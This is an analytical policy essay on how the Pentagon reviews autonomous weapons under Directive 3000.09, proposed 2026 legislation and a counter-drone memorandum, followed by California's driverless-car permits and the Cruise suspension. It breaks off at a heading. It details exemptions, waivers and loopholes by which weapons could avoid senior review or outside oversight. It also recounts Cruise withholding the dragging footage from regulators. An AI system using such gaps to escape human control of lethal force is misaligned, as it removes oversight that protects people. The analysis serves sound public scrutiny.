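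The revision also exempted defences that are located away from the base they protect but linked to it by a network. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out this change to Breaking Defense, which concluded that such a weapon could keep firing after losing contact with its operator. That conclusion arguably conflicts with the directive's definitions, under which operators must be able to intervene in a supervised weapon even when it fails, and failure includes jamming and degraded communications. A defence that nobody could stop once its link was down might therefore not count as supervised, and would then need both senior reviews.

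The directive calls for a program to document its claim to an exemption before formal development and again before fielding. An auditor could compare the early claim with the finished weapon, which is more than most exemptions allow. However, the directive does not appear to require anyone outside the program to confirm the claim. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks.

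### Classifying a ship's gun, a hunting munition and a guided missile

A ship's gun is autonomous if it picks out and shoots down incoming missiles without further input, even while a sailor supervises it. Such a gun is exempt from both reviews because it defends a crewed ship, it fires at equipment rather than people, and the sailor can stop it. It would need both reviews if the navy removed the sailor's ability to intervene or set the gun to fire at swimmers.

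A munition that circles over a battlefield and attacks any tank of a certain model also needs both reviews. The operator has chosen an area and a type of target, but the directive treats a model of tank as a general class, not a specific target group. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, so a munition designed to attack only a formation selected by an operator would be semi-autonomous and exempt.

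A missile that homes in on a target chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous. It can be semi-autonomous even if it finds the target only after launch, as long as its crew follows procedures that maximise the chance that nothing else is in the seeker's view. Reviewers therefore have to examine how crews will use the missile, because the hardware alone doesn't determine its category.

The patrol drone needs both reviews because it selects people as targets. It would still need both if it were armed with dye markers. The dye version needed a less senior signature under MIL-STD-882E because it could do so little harm, but the directive also covers non-lethal weapons, and a dye marker that hits a person meets neither condition of the non-lethal exemption.

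### Modified weapons and urgent waivers

A senior approval has no expiry date. But the weapon needs a new review before formal development and again before fielding if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from those in the approved version that the approval no longer covers them. The directive does not define how large that difference must be.

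Smaller changes require tests but no senior review. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change requires appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. A drone with monthly software updates could go through twelve rounds of tests a year without returning to the approvers. Since the updated weapon is compared with the approved version, enough small changes should eventually trigger a review, but someone has to track the cumulative difference. Commanders also need senior approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

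In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the two reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. An under secretary who expected a colleague to refuse approval could ask for a waiver instead, although the deputy secretary would have to accept that the need was urgent. A waiver can remove the senior approvals and their checks, but not the duties to test the weapon and review its legality, which are in other parts of the directive.

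Congress added an outside check in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* gives the secretary 30 days to tell the defence committees about any waiver, including the reason, the weapon concerned and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Congress learns of a waiver only after it is issued, when the weapon may already be in use, and the provision does not let Congress block it.

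### What the public knows about the reviews

The department has no public register of the weapons it has reviewed. The last public count came in March 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" up to that point, a period of more than six years.

Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations. Either no weapon had the features that trigger the review, or the department had waived the review for any that did. The first could be true because many weapons may have fitted the exemptions, and even in early 2023 the most advanced autonomous aircraft and ships were still experimental. Some teams may also have kept an operator in charge of target selection to avoid the review, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

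The Pentagon has since stopped saying whether any weapon has gone through review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes repeated refusals to comment on any particular weapon. One senior official said in August 2023 that the department had "started that process" but that the details were classified. The official might have meant that a weapon was under review or only that the new procedures were in operation.

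*Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a section of the U.S. Congress' authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, requires the secretary to report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, refused or exempted by waiver, and those still under review, with dates for the approvals and waivers. The 2026 act extended these lists to legal reviews.

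The first report was due on 31 December 2025 and also had to cover earlier years, so it should show whether the count ever rose above zero. There seems to be no public copy, and it is unclear whether the department delivered the report. Like the waiver notices, the reports must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, where the department could put the most informative parts.

Even a complete report would not have to list the many exempt weapons, such as the ship's gun and the guided missile, because they never enter the senior review. It also would not have to include the reasons for a decision, the test results or any disagreement among the approvers. A committee could learn from it that officials had approved a hunting munition in a certain month, but would need to ask for the file to learn why.

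### Pressure for a new directive in 2026

At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Republican Senator Joni Ernst and the Pentagon's technology chief agreed that the directive was out of date. Ernst said the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was "not designed to contemplate". Military Times reported that the administration had asked for $55 billion, up from $225 million, for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which develops autonomous weapons.

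Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and one of the officials who approve weapons before formal development, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He cited more capable technology, what adversaries could do and lessons from the war with Iran. He also said the policy has to reflect the different levels of risk that autonomous systems carry, and he expected it to change more often. The present directive draws few such distinctions, since a weapon needs either all three signatures or none.

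Bloomberg reported in June that the Pentagon had already approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. The document, which is unclassified but not public, envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

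This doctrine does not change the approvals in the directive, which already allows for such weapons, but it makes a heavier load of senior reviews more likely. If forces plan to let AI start attacks while a person watches, more of their weapons will count as autonomous, and those used for anything except defence will usually need both reviews. The directive does not require a human in the loop, although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that there always is one for critical operational decisions. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in April that a requirement for human judgment does not mean that a weapon operates with a human in the loop.

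On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It ordered the secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Associated Press reported that the new directive should account for AI's rapidly growing capabilities and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can steer and control.

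The order followed a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on being able to use it for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful. An internal approval rule would not settle that disagreement, because Pentagon officials can rewrite or waive it without Anthropic's consent.

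The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, but the 2023 directive appears still to be in force. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, included it as the current version as of 13 August, and no replacement had been publicly reported by 2 December. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) The department could have issued a replacement without publishing it, but a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons.

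The department has meanwhile moved ahead with plans to use more autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a November memo set out a schedule for it, with near-term deadlines for career fields, talks with Congress about legal powers and the choice of a commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is due to reach initial capability by October 2027, so it may begin work under a directive that one of the approvers has called out of date.

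### Too permissive or too slow

Mary Wareham, who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint". In her view, it helps the United States develop autonomous weapons within existing law and does nothing to stop them from spreading. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and other campaigners want a requirement for "meaningful human control" instead of "appropriate" judgment. The US government opposes a ban and argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

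That argument depends on how well a particular weapon works, so it supports testing weapons carefully before use, not exempting them from review. It also doesn't address Kallenborn's narrower objection that an attacking weapon could easily pass as a defensive one. The department could meet that objection without banning anything, for example by having the working group confirm each claim to an exemption.

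Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, so that operators don't become rubber stamps. This rule would be much easier to check than the directive's, because an auditor could look for the five seconds in a weapon's logs, whereas people can disagree about what counts as "appropriate" judgment. But an operator could still wait five seconds and approve the attack without thinking. The proposal also excludes time-critical defences and lets operational commanders waive the rule, a power the directive reserves for the deputy secretary. Two bills introduced in the Senate in 2026, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* and the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would also put rules for these weapons into law.

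Complaints about delay are usually about military approvals in general. Hegseth said in September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but he did not single out the directive. His department has gone further with weapons that shoot down drones. A memorandum described in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and generally gives lawyers ten days for a review. Officials must give written reasons for refusing a request, and if they do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

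Directive 3000.09 has no such deadlines, so a program could wait indefinitely for an answer. Similar deadlines would help, and written reasons for refusals would give auditors a record to check. But the counter-drone rules, as described, require reasons for refusing a weapon and not for approving it, which gives a hurried official a reason to approve. They would also do little to speed up the senior reviews, because many counter-drone weapons defend bases under supervision and are probably exempt already.

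Some delay may come from confusion about the rules. Scharre said the 2012 version did not make clear how to start a review or whom to contact. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer 2023 procedure would give program managers a green light, since they would know which requirements they had to meet. On that view, the revision made autonomous weapons easier to approve even though it removed none of the required signatures.

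Neither side can cite a public record of how long a senior review takes. The annual reports to Congress must give the date of each approval but need not include the date the review began. They might still show a long delay, because a weapon listed as under review in two consecutive reports would have waited at least the time between them.

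## Two 2026 efforts to change American military approvals

In June 2026, two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, proposed a bill that would put the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons into law. It would require an official to verify a list of facts before the military could use such a weapon. In a September memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to approve counter-drone systems faster and to explain any refusal.

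### Two risk levels, one review

The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026, a bill that Coons and Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate, would commit the Department of Defense to using autonomy and AI as much as practicable, under "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Most of its checks repeat those in Directive 3000.09. The bill mainly changes who performs the checks and how long the results remain valid.

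The department would have to put each autonomous weapon in one of two levels. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails to act as designed, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. The bill calls these "levels of human judgment" but doesn't specify how much judgment either level requires. The definitions also leave out how likely a failure is, so a gun that fails once in ten million shots would be Level 2, the same as one that fails once in ten. Under the safety standard MIL-STD-882E, the more reliable gun can get a lower risk rating.

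Level 2 weapons don't face a stricter review, because no other part of the bill refers to a weapon's level. The same official verifies the same matters at both levels, and the verification lasts equally long. Testing must be consistent with the possible consequences of an unintended attack, so a more dangerous weapon should get more testing, but that rule doesn't use the levels. The invented patrol drone from the previous sections would be Level 2 with live ammunition and probably Level 1 with dye markers, and it would go through the same review either way.

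The lack of a lighter review could make some fairly harmless weapons harder to approve. The bill has no equivalent of the directive's exemption for non-lethal devices such as jammers. A system that finds and jams enemy radars on its own would apparently need the full review, even at Level 1.

AI tools that are not weapons also have two levels. A tool is Level 2 if it uses data protected by federal privacy or health-records law, or if its failure would severely affect the mission it serves. The only difference between the levels is that the department must conduct a privacy assessment for every Level 2 tool. As written, this requirement includes a program that plans fuel deliveries and handles no personal data, if its failure would severely affect the mission.

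It is unclear how many of these tools would also need verification. The bill requires it for any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops or fields. But the bill's list of exceptions includes systems that are not weapons, which could exempt most of these tools. The list is supposed to contain only categories of autonomous weapon, so the drafters may not have intended such a broad exception.

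### One official and a three-year limit

The under secretary of defense for research and engineering would replace the directive's three approvers and would alone verify each weapon, before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and acquisition would lose their votes, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would keep only a right to be consulted before fielding.

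If a single official decided, Congress would know whom to question after a bad decision, and a program would not have to wait for the slowest of three offices. But the remaining official also oversees the department's research and technology, and may be reluctant to stop a weapon that their own office has supported. A policy official or a military officer with a veto is a useful check on that reluctance.

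The first review would take place before prototyping, earlier than the directive's. The second review would still include no separate check on the danger to bystanders. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) see important gaps in how civilians are protected, despite Congress's efforts to regulate military AI.

The director of operational test and evaluation would be responsible for much of the testing, and would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The tests would include a search for unanticipated behaviour and would apply however the department bought the weapon. This year's Pentagon budget request would cut the director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A smaller office with more tests to oversee would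 probably have to rely more on evidence from the weapons' developers.

The bill's clearest improvement on the directive is that a verification would expire after three years. A weapon already in service would then go through the pre-fielding review again "as if it had not been deployed". This would give reviewers a chance to notice changes outside the weapon, such as a new way for an enemy to disguise vehicles, even if nobody had altered the software.

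Weapons that the directive exempted would also need verification, unless one of the bill's own exceptions covered them. The renewal rule doesn't mention weapons that passed the directive's senior review, although the general duty to verify any weapon the department is fielding may cover them. The bill also doesn't specify whether troops must stop using a weapon if its verification lapses before the next review is complete. If they could keep using it, a slow review would extend the old approval.

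The department would have to treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified. A team that had only moved a sensor or changed a battery would then avoid a second review. But the bill doesn't define substantial similarity, name anyone to judge it or require a record of the judgment. The patrol drone with a retrained recognition model would look identical to the old one and run mostly the same code, but it might make different mistakes about who is an intruder. The testing rules would still require the team to check that the change had not degraded critical safety features, but the under secretary would not have to see the results.

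It is also unclear whether a variant gets its own three years or only the time left on the original. A team that released a new variant every two years would have reason to prefer the first reading.

### The legal waiver and the annual report

Before fielding, the under secretary must verify that lawyers have completed an updated legal review in coordination with the department's general counsel. The under secretary may temporarily waive that review "for longer than one year" if the department is deploying the weapon in response to a real conflict or for a compelling national interest. The drafters presumably meant "no longer than one year", but as written, the bill sets no upper limit on the waiver.

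The bill lets the verifying under secretary waive the updated legal review but not the verification itself. The directive's waiver does almost the opposite, since it can remove the senior approvals but not the legal review. The department's other rules on legal reviews would still apply, so a waiver under the bill might not excuse a program from those. Still, the under secretary could waive a document that might show the weapon to be unlawful, and the bill doesn't require a separate notice to Congress.

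The secretary would have to report to the defence committees by 31 January each year until 2037. The bill requires only that the report cover "the administration of this section". The existing annual reports, which end in 2029, must list approvals, refusals and waivers. Unless the committees insisted on similar lists, the new report could be less informative than the existing ones.

### Weapons that nobody watches continuously

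The bill would exempt some weapons from its review and from its general requirements for human judgment and testing. The exempt weapons include supervised ones that fire at equipment to stop a sudden or massed attack. The bill drops the directive's condition that people must be in the base or vehicle under attack, so a supervised gun protecting an empty depot would be exempt from the review.

The last exception covers weapons without continuous human monitoring and has three conditions. The secretary must first complete the bill's review, then determine that the weapon is safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives that people supervise continuously. Finally, the secretary must notify the defence committees of the intended use and wait 30 days, during which any one committee can block the exception by objecting.

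The secretary would need to compare the patrol drone with a supervised drone that the department had already verified for guarding bases. The supervised drone might do badly, for instance if tired operators approved nearly every shot it suggested. This test is more demanding than anything in the directive because it requires a comparison with an alternative as well as a complete file on the weapon itself.

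The committees might never see the comparison, though, because the notice only has to describe the intended use. They would need to request the evidence and read it within the 30 days, and if they did nothing, the exception would take effect. The bill doesn't specify whether an objection requires a committee vote or only a letter from the committee's chair. A president might also dispute that a committee can block the weapon, since the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983 that one chamber of Congress can't veto an executive decision by itself.

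The exception, perhaps unintentionally, takes the weapon out of the part of the bill that contains the three-year limit. A supervised weapon would return for review every three years, while an unsupervised one could pass once and never be reviewed again. The exception would not lift the bill's ban on autonomous weapons using lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment, but an official would still have to decide what was appropriate.

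### Targeting records and an incident repository

The Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of the bill in its draft of the annual defence authorisation act, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows Coons and Reed's bill but borrows substantially from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly contributed the requirement for "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

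The committee also tried to make the duty to allow human judgment more concrete. A weapon must let operators supervise it and intervene, give them adequate monitoring data, and have a fail-safe that enables manual control. An inspector could check most of these requirements by examining the weapon, which is much easier than deciding whether a commander exercised appropriate judgment.

The weapon must also keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. If the patrol drone shot a soldier returning to base, investigators could see what its sensors had detected. How much they could learn about why the software had classified him as an intruder would depend on what "logic" means for a trained model. A log might show that the model was 94% confident but not which feature of the image misled it.

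The department would also have to set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are worth recording because they are usually more common than accidents. If a drone aims at a friendly soldier six times and fires once, its owners will count only one incident unless someone reports the other five. The Coons–Reed bill itself requires neither the repository nor the targeting records.

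Reviewers could use the repository at the three-year renewal to compare the failures a program predicted before fielding with those troops later reported, and refuse renewal if the prediction was badly wrong. The published account of the committee's text includes neither this link nor any rule on who may read the entries. Without a duty to consult the repository, an under secretary could renew a verification based on the original test results.

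None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The House passed its authorisation bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate committee had approved its version, S.4784, by 18 votes to 9, but a motion to open debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Staff of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise on 28 November, when Huber published *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026). They could drop or rewrite the provisions on autonomous weapons.

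Both bills expire if Congress doesn't pass a final act before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The proposals might return in the next Congress, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee that would write the next version.

### Faster approvals for counter-drone systems

Hegseth's memorandum covers equipment that detects drones or brings them down. He signed it on 28 September, and the department released it on 2 October. It took effect without a vote in Congress. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, describes the memorandum's rules in the most detail.

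Under the memorandum, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Every barrier to approval must have a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalation, so an auditor should be able to find someone who can explain a six-month wait. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the body that leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. An official's silence doesn't count as approval, but after 30 days the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

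If another service or federal agency has already cleared a configuration or a way of using the equipment, officials must also use its paperwork to speed up the decision for commanders who face the same threat. A service can't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule is stricter than the Coons–Reed rule on variants, which requires only substantial similarity.

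When tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals so that troops can start using the equipment before the longer-term paperwork is complete. The published summaries include no maximum length for an interim approval and no criteria for a manageable risk. An official could set a short limit and firm conditions, or could let a temporary approval continue while the paperwork remained unfinished.

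Lawyers generally have ten days for a review, counted from when they have the information they need, so they don't have to guess from an incomplete file. Equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, doesn't go through extensive legal review.

In November, Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance, dated the 5th, that changed how legal reviews move through the department. The first version assigned a deputy general counsel for unmanned-systems programs to coordinate legal help. The correction removed that official from the guidance, along with a line about the deputy helping to coordinate a fielding review. Under the correction, components must send completed reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). The Pentagon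 did not immediately explain the change. It may only have corrected a mistake about the department's structure, but it gives a lawyer inside the task force a larger role in the process.

### The case for speed

Most safety reviews count the harm that a new system could do, but few count the harm from not having it. If a reviewer approves a jammer that disrupts an airliner's navigation, people will trace the decision back to the reviewer. If the reviewer keeps asking for more tests and a drone attacks the base in the meantime, people may blame only the attacker. Reviewers therefore have an incentive to be too cautious. The memorandum corrects this bias by making them count the danger of waiting.

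The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) visited ten bases and other sites where drones had intruded, and found that the military was not meeting its own requirements for dealing with them. Some approvals have also been slow. The memorandum aims to cut the wait for permission to run tested equipment on military networks from months to days or weeks. Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026) that radio-frequency permits and safety reviews caused other delays.

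But faster approvals would not have solved every problem the inspectors found. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon gives base commanders more control on countering drones* reports that several bases lacked the legal designation that lets commanders act fully against drones, and that local leaders were confused about which sites had it. A commander without that designation could receive a new jammer in a week and still have little authority to use it. The department's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, says the memorandum does not change the rules on operational use.

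### Who has to give reasons

The bill and the memorandum demand explanations from different people:

| Situation | Coons–Reed bill | Counter-drone memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| An official approves | The under secretary must verify a list of matters | The published summaries mention no duty to give reasons |
| An official refuses | No duty to give reasons | The official must sign an explanation for the task force |
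| An official does not answer | No deadline | The requester notifies the secretary's office after 30 days |
| Someone has approved a similar system | A substantially similar variant counts as verified | Officials must use the earlier paperwork |
| The approval gets old | Verification expires after three years | An interim approval may have a time limit |

Neither text requires a full written argument for approval. The bill would at least require the under secretary to verify particular facts, such as whether a monitoring system was in place. An auditor could catch a false verification, but the under secretary could tick every item without explaining why the evidence was good enough.

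The memorandum probably doesn't require officials to justify approvals. The department's announcement and the news reports all describe a duty to justify refusals but mention none for approvals, though these summaries may be incomplete. The legal and safety reviews still produce files for approvals, but those files show what each specialist found and may not show why the final official thought the findings were sufficient.

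Suppose a base near a city asks for a jammer, and a safety official worries that it will interfere with ambulance radios. To refuse, the official must write down the objection, sign it and send it to a task force whose spokesman said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". Under the memorandum, Vincent reported, officials are to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The official could instead approve the request by relying on a review from a desert base where the same jammer worked well. If ambulances later lose contact with their hospital, investigators may find no explanation of why the official thought the two places were comparable.

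The duty to explain refusals is worth having because it lets a requester answer the objection and protects a careful official who turns out to have been right. The collected refusals could also show the task force which faults keep recurring. But approval is now the easiest choice. Nobody has published figures on how officials have responded, so we don't know whether they now approve requests they would once have refused.

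Reusing earlier decisions could make a poorly reasoned approval more harmful. If the first base overlooked a fault, a second may adopt its conclusion, and a third may treat the two approvals as independent confirmation. An official at the third base can detect this only if the earlier files explain what the reviewers tested and where. The rule against repeating safety reviews makes an exception for material changes, but the published summaries don't make clear whether a new location counts as one.

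An incident in February 2026, seven months before the memorandum, shows why the location matters. Customs and Border Protection officers used a military laser at Fort Bliss, near El Paso, Texas, to shoot down what they thought were drug cartels' drones. The targets were metallic party balloons, according to *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The officers had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. The laser worked as its operators intended, so a review of the equipment alone might not have prevented the incident. Reviewers would also have needed to ask how the operators would recognise a drone and who would warn the airport.

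A short signed reason for each approval would fix much of the imbalance without bringing back the long waits. An official who relied on an earlier review could name it and explain in a few sentences why the new site was similar enough. This would take about as long as explaining a refusal, which officials must already do. In an emergency, the official could approve first and write the reasons within a day or two.

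The Coons–Reed bill would not supply those reasons for most counter-drone weapons. A supervised weapon that fires at incoming drones falls under the bill's exception for sudden attacks, so the under secretary would not have to verify it. An outside check may come from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026). In April, the inspectors began examining how far the services follow the task force's policies on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. The evaluation began before the memorandum existed, but the inspectors can revise its scope. If they sampled approvals, they would see whether officials had recorded their reasons anyway.

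## California's driverless car permits and the Cruise suspension

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV has no stake in the cars' success, whereas Pentagon officials approve weapons that their own department wants to use. The DMV grants permits in three stages, and a company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from another agency.

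In October 2023, the DMV suspended two permits held by Cruise, a robotaxi company 80% owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise had not told DMV officials about the dragging when it met them the day after the incident.

### Three permits and permission to charge

California's DMV announced its latest full revision of the rules on 28 April 2026. The *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 of the state's regulations covers testing, and a companion *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 covers deployment, meaning any use on public roads outside a testing program.

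The rules apply to cars that can drive themselves without constant human supervision, at least in some conditions. They don't cover driver-assistance systems that need a person to watch the road, so a company has a reason to describe an ambitious system as driver assistance. But the DMV may look beyond the company's description and consider demonstrations, other regulators' reports and news coverage when deciding whether the rules apply.

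| Stage | Who sits in the driver's seat | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained employee or contractor who can take over at once | Earlier tests in controlled conditions, $5 million of insurance or similar cover, and a description of the safety case |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, records of failures, collisions and hard braking, a remote link to staff, and a plan for emergency crews |
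| Deployment | Nobody, or a user who must be ready to take over | Another 50,000 miles without a driver (or with one, if the finished car needs one), a safety case, a data recorder, and the company's certificate that the cars are safe |

Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, of which up to 400,000 may be in other states.

The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. If a company's cars drive 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of miles) gives 95% confidence only that they injure someone less than once every 17,000 miles or so. At that rate, a fleet of 100 robotaxis each driving 170 miles a day could injure someone every day.

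Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case, which must cover equipment faults, dangers that arise even when everything works as designed, the AI itself, cybersecurity and daily operations. But the company submits only a description of the safety case and its supporting evidence, and it doesn't have to disclose proprietary aspects of the system's design. The DMV may ask for more information and consult outside experts. Whoever completes a plan or report for a deployment application must sign it under penalty of perjury.

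The DMV must approve a complete deployment application if the company's testing satisfies the department that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of an accident, death or injury. The rules set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. An incomplete application expires a year after the company submits it, so missing documents block approval without a formal refusal.

A testing permit lasts two years, but a deployment permit has no expiry date. A company needs new approval to operate in new areas, on new types of road or at different hours, to add a vehicle model, or to raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph. New driving software is not on the list, so a company could apparently change how its cars react after a collision without new approval. However, the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if the cars have autonomous functions that the company did not disclose.

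During testing, a company may carry members of the public but can't charge them. To run a paid robotaxi service, it must also meet the requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which the 2026 revision left unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). In August 2023, two months before the crash, the CPUC had authorised Cruise and its rival Waymo to operate driverless vehicles in San Francisco, as KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported. The city had asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before allowing any expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

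### Grounds for refusal and suspension

The DMV may refuse a company a permit if the company has broken the rules for autonomous vehicles or if the DMV finds that the company's cars pose an unreasonable risk. The company then has 60 days to request a hearing before the DMV's director or the director's representative, so the first appeal goes to the agency that refused the permit.

After deployment, the grounds for suspension or revocation depend on how quickly the DMV wants to act. The main ones are:

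| After 30 days' notice | Immediately |
|---|---|
| The company's insurance or other financial cover lapses | The cars pose an imminent hazard |
| The company gives incorrect or misleading information in any submission | The company misrepresents information about the safety of its driving system |
| The company fails to answer a request for information properly or on time | The cars have autonomous functions that the company did not disclose |
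| The company breaks any other deployment rule | The driving system is under an open federal recall (affected cars only) |
| The DMV has other good cause to find an unreasonable risk | Federal regulators find that the system disables required safety equipment |

An imminent hazard is a condition that is substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury before officials can finish investigating it.

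Misleading information can fall under either ground. A company that overstated its mileage might get 30 days' notice, while one that hid a dangerous manoeuvre could lose its permit the same day. Neither ground mentions intent, so the DMV apparently doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it.

The testing rules do not list misrepresentation as a separate ground for action against a permit. If a company misleads the DMV while it is still testing, the department has to argue that the company broke another rule or that its conduct created an unreasonable risk. The department must give 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit unless there is an imminent hazard.

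### The crash and the meeting

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. She fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over and travelled about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph, with her underneath the whole way.

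Cruise later explained that the car had wrongly classified the frontal collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic was dangerous here because the software had the pedestrian's location wrong. The manoeuvre is often a sensible response to a problem, and the 2026 rules require companies to describe how a car will perform it, where practicable, after a dangerous system failure.

The next day, Cruise's representatives met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. The video the DMV saw ended with the first stop, and according to the DMV, Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage, received it on 13 October and suspended the permits on 24 October.

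Cruise said it had tried to send the full 45-second video but that "internet connectivity issues" had cut it short, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). Even if a bad connection kept officials from seeing the end of the video, it would not explain why nobody told them what the end showed.

### How much weight each deficiency carried

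The order suspending the deployment permit cites the dragging and Cruise's failure to disclose it as separate grounds. It finds that the manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury and that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. It also finds that Cruise's omission made it harder for the department to evaluate the cars effectively and in time.

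The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit in a separate *Order of Suspension*, which linked the finding of an unreasonable risk to what Cruise had left out at the meeting. Concealment itself could therefore count as a danger to the public, because officials can't restrict a hazard they don't know about.

The disclosure finding was firmer than the safety finding. The deployment order states as fact that Cruise failed to mention the second movement, but its safety reasoning extrapolates from one crash to the rest of the fleet. The regulation required a determination that the vehicles were "not safe", which is stronger than a finding that they may lack an ability.

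But safety was probably a real concern for the DMV. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. A safety driver could stop a car from pulling over on top of someone, but would not make the company more open with officials. If the DMV had cared only about honesty, it would have had less reason to leave that permit in place.

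The timing fits either explanation. The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted. The dragging alone may not have alarmed it enough for an immediate suspension, or it may just have needed the time to investigate. The public record doesn't show whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had described the dragging on 3 October.

### Later findings and penalties

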